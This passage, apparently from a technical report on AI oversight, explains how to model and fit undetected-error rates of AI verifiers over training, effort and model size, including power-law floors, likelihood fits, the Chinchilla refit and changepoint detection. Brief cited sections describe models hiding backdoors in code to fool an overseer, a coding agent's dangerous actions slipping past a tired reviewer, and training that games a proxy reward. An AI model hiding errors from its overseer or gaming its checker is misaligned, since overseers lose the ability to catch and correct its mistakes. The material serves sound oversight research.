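In the example of 1,000 outputs, q₀ was 20% and β₀ was 25%, so q₀β₀ is 5%. Without spillover (g = 0), the raw error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the undetected-error rate stays at 5% because the detectable errors never reached the user. The miss rate climbs from 25% to 100% because the verifier misses every error that remains. If g = 0.2, the undetected-error rate falls to 2%. If g is one third, it falls to zero.

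The argument therefore gives an upper limit for the final rate, not a lower one. It implies a floor above zero only if spillover is too weak to clear the errors that the verifier misses, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that the kinds of errors the verifier misses stay fixed while the student changes, which Rajput and colleagues consider their least realistic assumption.

### The simulated floor

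Rajput and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation in which the student was a simple classifier that sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier accepted any answer the student gave on a fixed 70% of the input space. Elsewhere, it worked out its own answer and accepted the student's only if the two matched. The loop ran for eight rounds with 20 random seeds.

| Version of the loop | Raw error at the end | Undetected errors at the end |
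|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Training on rejected answers | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| Training on rejected and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Perfect verifier, training on everything | 24.8% | 0% |

Training on the rejected answers lowered the undetected-error rate from about 33% to 25%, below the argument's maximum of 33.4%. In further runs, the final rate rose from 9% to 36% as the initial miss rate rose from 19% to 96%. Requiring four verifiers with different blind regions to agree lowered the final rate from 25% to 14%, while adding random audits of 40% of the items lowered it only to 22%.

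These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. Rajput and colleagues concede that the floor and its growth with the miss rate are "close to structural", because they built into the simulation a region that training never reaches and where the verifier accepts everything. The zero for a perfect verifier follows from the definition of u, since q × β is zero when β = 0, however badly the student performs. The maximum, q₀β₀, is only approximate, because the final rate slightly exceeded it at the smallest miss rate they tried. They attribute this to the student's limited ability to learn.

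The curve may also not have levelled off by round eight. The reported floor is the average of the last three rounds, which would be much the same if the rate were still falling slowly. At the end, 30.4% of the student's answers were wrong. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted made up 24.9% of all answers, which left 5.5% as detectable errors, more than half of the 10.3% at the start. In the proof, the undetected rate reaches its limit only when the detectable errors are gone. If training had continued until then, with the same ratio of spillover as before, the undetected rate would have ended near 15%.

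The student may instead have reached the limit of what it could learn. Even with a perfect verifier and training on every item, it got 24.8% of answers wrong after eight rounds. In that case the curve could really have been flat at the end, but partly because of the student's limits, which the proof leaves out.

No experiment with real language models showed the floor. Showing it would have required a loop that improved the student, but fine-tuning harmed both students that Rajput and colleagues trained, with every teacher they tried. With repeated training, raw error rose to as much as 100% as the student lost the ability to write answers in the expected format. The q₀β₀ argument is a good reason to include a floor in the fitted formula, but it does not show that the floor is above zero.

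### Slow start, fast middle, slow end

The curves so far fall fastest at the beginning. But some overseers catch almost nothing until they have enough time or skill, then improve quickly, and then more slowly. This produces an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*.

One way to derive it is to give each error a threshold. The overseer misses the error until x, which might be the time allowed per item, passes that threshold. If most thresholds lie near some value x₀ and fewer lie far above or below it, the share caught rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. When the logarithms of the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve, the share still missed is 1/(1 + (x/x₀)^b). With a floor, the trajectory is

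u(x) = c + a / (1 + (x/x₀)^b).

When x is much larger than x₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is approximately c + a·(x/x₀)^(−b), a power law with a floor. If b = 1 and x = 10x₀, the sigmoid is above the floor by 9.1% of a, and the power law by 10% of a. An analyst who has only late measurements can use the simpler formula. If the sigmoid is symmetric in x rather than in log x, the late part is approximately an exponential with a floor.

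Early measurements can be badly misleading under this mechanism because the curve starts high and nearly flat, so the overseer could appear to have stopped improving. The delayed exponential that Evans and colleagues favour carries the same risk, as does any check in which the overseer must find a lead and then spend time following it up.

### Why model size needs its own argument

The removal argument does not apply to model size. A larger model is not a later stage of a smaller one, so there is no stock of errors that shrinks from one measurement to the next. Models of different sizes differ in how many errors they make and how hard those errors are to spot.

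Rajput and colleagues measured the second of these on school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. It missed 12% of wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion. The results for the largest students are too noisy to show whether the miss rate then levels off. Stronger verifiers missed fewer errors. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter student, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers missed 5% to 9%. However, one of these two, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If both student and verifier grow stronger, the two effects oppose each other, and the miss rate can rise or fall.

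Engels and colleagues propose a formula for how each side's skill depends on its general ability. Below some level of ability g₁, a model cannot do the task and its skill stays at a low plateau. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises linearly. Above g₂, the model has mastered the task and its skill stops rising. They first tested the formula on a counting game with a known winning strategy, in which models wrote programs that played each other. The results showed all three parts of the curve, with some scatter at low ability. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to choose between the full formula and simpler versions.

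Skill here is an Elo rating, as in chess, and ratings translate into the overseer's chance of winning by

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when the evader leads by 400 points. If the overseer has reached its upper plateau while the evader is still improving, the overseer's chance of winning falls towards zero. If both have reached their plateaus, it levels off at a value set by the difference between their ratings. In that case, the levelling does not show whether any errors are impossible to catch.

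A win rate also differs from a miss rate. In the game about hiding backdoors in code, more capable models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of less capable models. In the terms used here, the increase in wins came from something closer to q than to β.

### When more checking makes things worse

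On the budget axis, the formulas above assume that extra effort never does harm, which may not hold when reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a person who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. An automatic guard sends the riskier-looking actions to the person and lets the rest through. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

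| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing too few actions lets dangerous ones past the guard, and reviewing too many exhausts the person, so the curve is U-shaped. As noted earlier, a further check on the same output can only reject more, but here the additional reviews are of other outputs, and they make every later review worse. Turan assumed the fatigue rule instead of measuring it on people, and tested it on only 125 actions chosen to be difficult. The simulation therefore shows that a U-shape is possible, but not where the turning point would be for a real reviewer.

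Longer reasoning can also reduce a model's accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics, and the models kept returning to the irrelevant details. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. For DeepSeek R1, the researchers put five distracting passages in the prompt, sampled several answers per question and ranked them by length. Its accuracy was 70% on the shortest answers and 30% on the longest. The effect varied between models and tasks, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers designed their tasks to provoke the problem, and all the models were from 2025 or earlier. The models were also solving problems rather than checking work, and in the code-review comparison by Shen and colleagues, more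 effort helped.

A fit to the falling half of a U-shaped curve would predict a floor, or a decline to zero, where the real curve rises. The simplest protection is to measure at least one budget well above the intended one.

### Training against the checker

A similar turn can happen during training, when the system learns to satisfy its checker. An early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), trained a model against a proxy, which is a learned imitation of human preferences. It compared the proxy's score with the score from the "gold" standard that the proxy was meant to imitate. As Rajput and colleagues summarise it, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, so the two curves moved further apart.

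When the student trains only on corrected answers, Rajput and colleagues instead expect the undetected-error rate to level off while the verifier's own figures improve or hold steady. They expect a rise only if the verifier's accepted answers also go into the training data, because the student would then learn the mistakes the verifier misses. Their simulation partly supported this prediction. Training on accepted answers left more undetected errors than training on corrections alone (29.6% against 24.9%), but the rate still fell.

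A trajectory that falls and then rises needs either a formula with a turning point or a separate curve for each stretch. The table below lists the mechanisms, where t stands for steps or readings and x for any horizontal coordinate.

| Mechanism | Formula | Limit | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every removable error has the same chance of removal at each step | c + a·e^(−kt) | c, which may be zero | The part above c halves at regular intervals |
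| Removal rates vary between errors (gamma distribution) | a·(1 + t/τ)^(−b) | Zero | Each step removes a smaller fraction than the last; a straight line on two logarithmic axes at large t |
| Rates vary, and some errors are never removed | c + a·(1 + t/τ)^(−b) | c | The line on logarithmic axes bends and flattens; the same errors escape every time |
| The system trains only on errors that the overseer catches | q₀β₀ − g·D₀·(1 − (1 − r)ᵗ) | At most about q₀β₀, possibly zero | The raw error rate falls while the miss rate rises |
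| Each error needs a minimum amount of effort or skill to catch | c + a/(1 + (x/x₀)^b) | c | High and flat, then steep, then flat on a logarithmic horizontal axis |
| Overseer and system both gain skill between a lower and an upper plateau | Elo formula applied to two bent lines | Depends on the difference between the upper plateaus | Bends where either side starts or stops improving |
| Fatigue, distraction or training against the checker | No single formula | No floor at the low point | The error rate falls, then rises; the checker's own score may keep improving |

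## Fitting the curve

Fitting the power law with a floor, c + a·x^(−b), means finding the floor c, the height a and the decay exponent b that best match the counts of undetected errors. The data below are invented and represent 1,000 outputs at each of five checkpoints.

| Training steps (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 120 | 70 | 45 | 33 | 26 |

The counts follow the curve 2% + 10%·x^(−1), rounded to whole numbers, so the true floor is 2%, though a real analyst would not know this.

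### The likelihood of the counts

Suppose checkpoint i has kᵢ undetected errors among nᵢ outputs, and a trial curve puts the rate there at uᵢ. With independent outputs the count is binomial, and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities gives the log-likelihood,

ℓ = Σ [kᵢ ln uᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − uᵢ)],

apart from a term that is the same for every curve. The best fit is the curve with the highest ℓ. To fit the miss rate instead, count only the wrong outputs in nᵢ.

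Fitting counts instead of percentages automatically gives larger samples more weight. It also works when the audit found no errors at a checkpoint. Zero errors in 300 outputs add 300·ln(1 − u) to the log-likelihood, where u is the error rate. This term is about −3.0 at a rate of 1% and closer to zero at lower rates, so the checkpoint lowers the fitted curve by a finite amount.

Known rates of labeling error can also go into the likelihood. For an audit of accepted outputs, the analyst converts the true error share predicted by the curve into the share the faulty labels would show, then compares that with the audit counts. Correcting each point before the fit can produce impossible values. For example, with a specificity of 0.98, a measured error rate of 1% becomes negative after correction.

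### Searching for the best values

The undetected-error rate is a share, so c and every value on the curve must lie between 0 and 1. A fit without these limits may return a negative floor, which usually means the data cover too short a range or the formula is wrong.

1. Divide the horizontal coordinates by the smallest one, so that the first point is at x = 1. The amplitude a is then the curve's height above the floor at the first measurement.
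2. Lay out a grid of trial pairs (c, b). Include c = 0 exactly.
3. For each pair, find the a that maximises ℓ. With c and b fixed, uᵢ is a straight-line function of a, so ℓ has only one peak. Unless a limit gets in the way, the peak is where Σ xᵢ^(−b)·(kᵢ − nᵢuᵢ)/(uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)) = 0.
4. Record ℓ for every pair, and start a local optimiser from several of the best pairs, chosen far apart. It can now adjust all three numbers together.
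5. Compare the end points. If they differ in c but hardly in ℓ, report that, because the data do not determine the floor.

Solving for the amplitude separately makes the search much easier. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, used the same idea on a five-parameter formula for the training loss of language models. Near the best fit, the error was far more sensitive to changes in the exponents than to changes in the two amplitudes. The ratio between the steepest and flattest directions was about 3.5 × 10¹¹. When they solved for the floor and amplitudes by least squares at each trial pair of exponents, the ratio fell to about 11.

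Starting the optimiser from several points matters because a single run can settle on a poor fit. In the same researchers' simulations with noisy data, fitting from one random start gave errors of as much as 296% in a scaling exponent. The worst error was 44% with a grid of starts and a more stable form of the equation, and 34% with the separated search.

Many curve-fitting programs search over the logarithm of the floor to keep it positive. This does no harm for training loss, whose floor is clearly above zero. But the floor for undetected errors may be zero, which has no finite logarithm, so this kind of search cannot reach it exactly.

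### Checking the residuals

The difference between the observed and fitted counts, divided by its expected standard deviation, is the Pearson residual:

(kᵢ − nᵢuᵢ) / √(nᵢuᵢ(1 − uᵢ)).

If the model is right, about two thirds of these residuals should lie between −1 and 1, with no pattern in their order. In the example, the best curve with c = 0 has residuals of roughly 0.6, −0.7, −0.7, 0.0 and 0.9. None is large, but they are positive at the ends and negative in the middle, as expected when a curve without a floor is fitted to data that have one.

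Large residuals with no pattern suggest *overdispersion*, meaning that the counts vary more than the binomial model predicts. This can happen when training runs differ, outputs come in related groups, or labellers apply different standards. A rough check is to divide the sum of squared residuals by the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters. A result well above 1 suggests overdispersion. With five points and three parameters, the divisor is only two, so the check is weak unless the analyst has repeated measurements at some checkpoints.

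The usual remedy is a *beta-binomial* likelihood. It treats the true rate at each checkpoint as a random draw from a beta distribution centred on the curve. If ρ is the correlation between two outputs at the same checkpoint, the variance of the count becomes

n·u(1 − u)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 outputs, a correlation of only 0.002 triples the variance. The beta-binomial is right when residuals scatter too widely around a curve of the right shape. If the residuals follow a pattern, the analyst should reconsider the curve's formula first, because extra variance would only hide the misfit.

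### The trouble with a straight line through logarithms

A quicker method is to plot ln u against ln x and fit a straight line. In the example, the line gives an exponent of 0.55. It predicts an undetected-error rate of 0.7% at 160,000 steps, where the true rate is 2.1%, even though it explains 97% of the variation in the logarithms.

Fitting a straight line to ln u against ln x assumes that undetected errors fall toward zero. The equation ln u = ln a − b·ln x is the same as u = a·x^(−b), which has no floor, so the method excludes c > 0 regardless of the data. It also fails when a checkpoint has no undetected errors, because ln 0 is undefined. Dropping that checkpoint discards one of the lowest measurements, and replacing the zero with a small value makes the point's position depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, such as half an error or a twentieth of one.

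Fitting an ordinary line also gives each point the same weight. The variance of ln(k/n) is approximately (1 − u)/(n·u), so the first point, with 120 errors, has about a fifth of the variance of the last, with 26. A likelihood fit gives the more precise points more weight.

Viering and Loog note that some studies of learning curves fit the logarithms of their data by simple least squares, but that minimizing squared error on the original scale requires a non-linear fit. They also question assuming normally distributed errors on that scale when a loss cannot be negative. Modeling counts with a binomial distribution avoids this problem because it only allows values between zero and the number of trials.

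An analyst can take logarithms and still keep the floor c by comparing ln(c + a·x^(−b)) with the logarithm of the measurement. This is the usual approach for training loss, which is never zero. It fails when an error count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### A high floor or a slow decline

In the example, the rate falls from 12% to 2.6%. If the floor is 2%, the part above it falls by a factor of 17, from 10% to 0.6%. If the floor is zero, the rate falls by a factor of only 4.6. A fit with a lower floor therefore has a smaller exponent, and the two changes largely cancel over the measured range.

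The table shows how far the log-likelihood is below its maximum for 16 pairs of c and b, with the best amplitude for each. A difference of 1 means the data are about 2.7 times less probable.

| | b = 0.60 | b = 0.75 | b = 1.00 | b = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0% | **1.0** | 3.9 | 19.2 | 58.3 |
| c = 1% | 2.0 | **0.4** | 3.8 | 15.9 |
| c = 2% | 5.8 | 2.0 | **0.0** | 2.7 |
| c = 3% | 11.9 | 7.3 | 2.7 | **0.9** |

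On a contour map, the bold cells would lie along a long, narrow ridge. The fit worsens quickly across the ridge, but by no more than one unit along it from a floor of zero to a floor of 3%. The four curves give similar rates at the last checkpoint, between 2.2% and 3.2%, but at 160,000 steps they predict 0.5%, 1.2%, 2.1% and 3.0%.

The ridge comes from the data and the formula, so a better optimiser cannot remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same three-parameter formula to simulated training losses and found that the near-best combinations of floor, amplitude and exponent formed an elongated, curved region. In another simulated data set, two curves each came within 1% of the best possible value of the fitting objective, but at 300 times the largest scale in the data, their estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

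### A famous fit that stopped too early

The best-known example of an incorrectly fitted floor comes from the training loss of language models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Training loss is not an error rate and involves no overseer, but the example is useful because the formula has a floor and other researchers have refitted the data several times.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to work out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. They called the large model they built from the results Chinchilla, and their formula became the *Chinchilla scaling law*:

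L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. E corresponds to c. The fit minimised the Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss squares small differences but grows only in proportion to large ones, so outliers have less influence. The local optimiser L-BFGS ran from a grid of 4,500 starting points.

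In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit without the original data. They recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading model size and computing effort from each dot's position and the loss from its colour. They left out five runs that had very little data for their model size and fitted the other 240.

| Parameter | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
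|---|---|---|
| E, irreducible loss | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The irreducible loss rose by about four of the refit's standard errors. The original team confirmed that the difference arose because they had averaged the Huber losses over the training runs instead of adding them. With the objective on that scale, the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. Thousands of starting points did not help, because the stopping rule was the same for all of them.

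The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term B/D^β by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The early stopping also explains the suspiciously narrow uncertainty ranges. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with computing effort. They obtained it by refitting resampled data, but those refits also stopped early, close to their starting values, so their results were nearly identical. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval roughly 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

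The refit supports the original practical advice. It recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their own fitted formula had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the guidance is robust. The Chinchilla team wanted to know how to divide a compute budget, and the wrong floor did not affect their other two methods for working that out. This is less reassuring for someone studying undetected errors, who may want to estimate the floor itself.

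### More stable ways to fit it

Work in 2026 has made the search more reliable, but the floor still depends on choices that the data do not settle. Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to 217 of the recovered runs. With squared error, their separated search and an established fitting program both gave an irreducible loss of 1.905. Using logarithms of the loss gave 1.893, and the program's Huber option gave 1.827, so the choice of what to minimise moved the floor by about 0.08.

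The estimates also show the trade-off between the floor, E, and the exponent, β, in which a higher floor goes with a faster decline towards it. The original fit has E = 1.69 and β = 0.285, the refit has E = 1.82 and β = 0.366, and the squared-error fit has E = 1.91 and β = 0.459.

Mlodozeniec and Frei wanted to guarantee that no better fit exists. They divide the parameter space into boxes and rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter never lowers the predictions. The predictions at a box's lowest and highest corners then bound every prediction inside it, which limits how good any fit in the box could be. Their program discards boxes that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far, and splits the others until any remaining improvement would be negligible.

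This method was used to check the standard procedure on four published sets of training losses. With 3,125 starting points, the procedure reached an objective value between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. A denser grid usually improves the fit but isn't guaranteed to.

The same method can find the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal fits. Finding each limit took less than a minute for a three-parameter curve like the one used here, but the five-parameter Chinchilla law needed too much computation at the required precision. These limits also don't account for randomness in the measurements, which must be handled separately.

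The two teams disagree about the objective. Czech and colleagues prefer squared error on the loss itself because, in most of six experiments, they found no strong evidence that the noise changes with the computing budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei say that using logarithms has given them better forecasts, but they call this anecdotal. Analysts of undetected errors have an easier choice because they can use the sample size to estimate how noisy a binomial count should be.

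### Which points to include

The *fitting window* is the range of the horizontal axis used in the fit. Analysts often leave out the earliest points because many formulas describe only the later part of a decline. For example, c + a·x^(−b) grows without limit as x approaches zero, but no error rate can exceed 100%. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, make the same objection to the Chinchilla law, which predicts an infinite loss for a model with no training data. Their alternative formula levels off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With one horizontal coordinate, it reduces to the S-shaped curve for errors with different thresholds. Using such a formula may let analysts keep the early points.

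Early points can also have too much influence on the fit. They usually contain the most errors, so the binomial likelihood gives them a lot of weight even if the system behaved differently then. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a few noisy small-scale runs could dominate a fit to training-loss data, and removed about 4% of the data. The Huber loss can limit the influence of such points without removing them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it treated their low-compute runs as outliers, and that a setting penalizing outliers more heavily fitted those runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

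Checkpoints from the middle of a run may need separate treatment. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a model halfway through a long learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. If undetected errors behave similarly, a curve fitted to checkpoints from one run will partly reflect the schedule.

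Dropping points can remove evidence about the floor. Without the first checkpoint in the example, the best curve with a floor of zero is only 0.2 below the maximum log-likelihood, compared with 1.0 when all five points are included. Most of the evidence for a floor came from the contrast between the steep early decline and the flatter end. In the Chinchilla refit, restoring the five excluded runs, only 2% of the data, raised E from 1.82 to 1.89 and the standard error of B from about 1,300 to more than 60,000.

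An analyst who tries several windows and picks one can therefore choose the conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) shows how reasonable such choices can look. The study left out the runs with the two smallest amounts of training data because their loss was still falling when training ended and including them made the fit unstable. It also tried several Huber settings and kept the one that fit best. The first reason for leaving out the runs has some independent support, but instability may be a sign that the data do not determine the parameters, and excluding points for that reason makes the final fit look more certain than it is.

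Choosing after seeing the results is easier to defend when the choice helps the rival explanation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compared a new formula with the Chinchilla law, using the combination of data and optimiser that suited the Chinchilla law best. Adding runs with other batch sizes and training lengths had raised that law's error on one set of held-out runs from 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 11.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the paper left those runs out.

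The safest rule for choosing which points of an oversight-gap trajectory to fit is one written down before the fit and based on how the measurements were made, such as starting once the learning rate has finished its initial rise. If the analyst has no such reason in advance, they should fit every plausible window and show how the floor changes. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded their five runs after seeing that the formula described them badly, but they also published the fit that included them.

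## Finding breaks in the trajectory

When we fit one formula to a whole trajectory, we assume that one process produced all of it. If the process changed partway through, a single curve averages two different declines and may not forecast either one. A *changepoint* is a point on the horizontal axis where the trajectory starts to follow a different curve.

### Where breaks come from

The system may begin to make a new kind of error. A coding agent that gains access to a database can corrupt it, and a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong logic may miss the corruption. The number of undetected errors then jumps or stops falling, and the earlier data points are little help in predicting how fast the new errors will disappear.

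Cutting the learning rate can produce a break in the trajectory without any new kind of error. Smaller updates stop the model's weights from bouncing around a good solution, so training loss often drops soon after a cut. The loss then flattens, partly because the weights move more slowly. A plateau in undetected errors late in a run may have the same cause. Plotting the learning rate under the trajectory shows whether the plateau coincides with a cut, and a second run with a later cut shows whether the plateau also comes later.

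Conversely, an error curve can drop unexpectedly late in the trajectory. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The error fell slowly as the training set grew to about 415 examples and much faster after that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that sudden improvements, reversals and trendless curves are common when larger models are tested on practical tasks. Both studies measured task performance without an overseer, but an overseer whose errors each have a threshold, as in the S-shaped curve, would also produce a late drop.

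### Changes in the measurement

Climate scientists have long had to distinguish real changes in the weather from those caused by their instruments. According to *Short Communication* (2020), American weather stations move or get new gauges about six times a century on average. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes how replacing a gauge shifts the recorded average and biases later analysis. When the cause of a shift is unknown, *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone researchers, recommends checking nearby stations. A shift at only one station suggests a local cause, such as a new instrument.

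To separate changes in the system from changes in the overseer, an analyst can keep a second overseer that never changes as a reference. Suppose the undetected-error rate is 5.0% at checkpoint 8 under the old overseer and 3.0% at checkpoint 9 under a new one. The analyst runs the old overseer on checkpoint 9 and gets 4.8%, so the system accounts for 0.2 points of the drop and the new overseer for 1.8. Users receive fewer errors, but replacing the overseer lowers the rate only once, and a curve fitted across the replacement would treat the drop as part of a continuing decline. Changing the reference labels or test items, by contrast, moves the measured rate without affecting users.

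A dated log of such changes saves much of the work that follows. If the analyst knows when the overseer changed, they can fit a separate level to the curve from that date onward and use the ordinary statistical test. The methods below are for breaks whose location is unknown.

### One unknown break

*Segmented regression* fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown point ψ:

u(x) = α + βx + δ·(x − ψ)₊.

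The last bracket is zero before ψ and equals x − ψ after it, so the slope is β before the break and β + δ after it. The analyst tries many values of ψ, finds the best α, β and δ for each, and keeps the combination with the highest likelihood.

The counts below are invented and assume 300 outputs at each of ten checkpoints. They follow the curve 10%·x^(−0.8), which has no break or floor, and are rounded to whole numbers.

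| Training steps (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 30 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Power law, fitted | 29.8 | 17.1 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Two segments, fitted | 25.9 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

When both slopes are free, the second is too close to zero to be distinguished from it with these data. An analyst might therefore set it to zero and refit. The bottom row shows the result, a steady fall until about 4,400 steps and then a plateau at 2.1%. The log-likelihood of this fit is 4.6 units higher than that of a single straight line, and the usual 5% threshold for one extra parameter is 1.9, so the break looks well established.

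It is a mistake to compare the two segments with a straight line, because a line with a bend will fit any flattening curve better, whether or not anything changed. They should be compared with a smooth decaying curve. Here the power law fits 1.5 units better than the two segments and uses one parameter fewer. Ordinary sampling noise could reverse a difference that small, so ten real measurements like these would not show which model is right. But the two forecasts differ widely. At 20,000 steps the power law predicts an error rate of 0.9% and the plateau predicts 2.1%, so 1,000 outputs checked there should contain about 9 errors if the power law holds and about 21 if the plateau does.

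The location of the break is also uncertain, since moving it anywhere between about 3,000 and 6,000 steps worsens the fit by no more than 1.5 units. Fang and Siegmund (2020), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, explain that evidence about a jump lies close to the jump, while evidence about a change of slope is spread over a long stretch. In 350 years of temperatures from central England, they found a change of slope with a p-value of about 6 in 100,000. Their best estimate of its date was 1969, but the 95% confidence region ran from 1895 to 1990.

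### Several breaks in a finished run

A long run may have several breaks, and the analyst rarely knows how many. More breaks always improve the fit, so a search needs a penalty for each one. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a fast way to do this called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). With m changepoints, it minimises

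(sum of C over the m + 1 segments) + λ·m,

where C measures how badly the best fit describes a segment, usually as minus twice its log-likelihood, and λ is the penalty. A common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, sets λ to p·ln n, where n is the number of points and p the number of parameters that each break adds.

Trying every combination of breaks would take too long on a long series. PELT builds the answer from left to right.

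1. Let F(s) be the lowest penalised cost for the first s points, starting from F(0) = −λ.
2. For each s, consider every earlier point t as the last changepoint. The cost is F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) + λ, and F(s) is the smallest of these.
3. Drop t for good if F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) is already at least F(s). Splitting at s will always do at least as well from then on. (This form of the rule holds when C comes from the log-likelihood.)
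4. At the end, trace the chosen changepoints back from the last point.

The third step saves time without changing the answer. If the number of breaks grows with the data, the expected computing time is proportional to the number of points. Few trajectories have enough checkpoints for the time saved to matter, since ten checkpoints have only 55 possible segments.

The simplest version of the method assumes a constant error rate within each segment. Each break adds a level and a location, so p = 2 and λ = 4.6. Applied to the ten counts above, this version gives these results.

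| Number of breaks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 43.2 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Misfit plus penalty | 43.2 | 14.3 | **12.4** | 15.1 |

PELT finds two breaks, so the error rate appears to be 10% at the first checkpoint, 4.3% over the next three and 2.1% from then on. This is the best fit with a constant rate in each segment, but the data came from a gradual decline. Fitting a decaying curve to each segment would avoid this problem, but each segment would then need more points than the curve has parameters, and ten checkpoints are too few for more than one or two segments.

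PELT lets the level jump at a break, as we would expect when an overseer is replaced. Segmented regression makes the two lines meet at the break, so it fits a bend, which is the more natural shape when the system starts improving faster or slower.

### Watching a live run

Both of those methods look back over a completed series. During training, the question is whether something has just changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for each possible *run length* r, the number of observations since the last change, and update it whenever a new one arrives. Let πᵣ be the probability of the new observation if the current run has length r, and let H be the chance of a change at any step. The update is

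- P(r + 1, all data) = P(r, earlier data) × πᵣ × (1 − H), if the run continues;
- P(0, all data) = Σᵣ P(r, earlier data) × πᵣ × H, if a new run starts with the next observation.

Dividing by the total turns these into probabilities. Adams and MacKay applied the method to stock returns, measurements from a drilled well and the dates of British mining disasters. The disaster dates are the most similar to counts of undetected errors.

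Suppose ten checkpoints of 300 outputs each have produced 60 undetected errors, or 2%, and the analyst expects the rate to change about once in fifty checkpoints (H = 0.02). The next checkpoint has 15 errors. If the rate has not changed, the chance of exactly 15 is about 0.14%. If it has, the chance is about 2.4%, assuming that new rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5%. Weighting these chances by 0.98 and 0.02 gives a 26% probability that the rate has changed. If the following checkpoint also has 15 errors, the probability that the change came at the first of the two rises to 86%. A higher H would detect changes sooner but produce more false alarms.

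The basic method assumes that the observations within a run come from the same distribution. A steadily falling error rate violates this assumption, so a healthy training run could look like a string of changes. The analyst can instead model each run as a declining curve, since the update works with any model that supplies πᵣ.

### False alarms from searching and from correlated checkpoints

The usual 5% significance threshold applies to a break whose location the analyst chose in advance. If the analyst instead tests many locations and picks the most convincing one, a chance fluctuation is more likely to pass. If ten candidate breaks were independent, at least one would pass by chance about 40% of the time. Neighbouring candidates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

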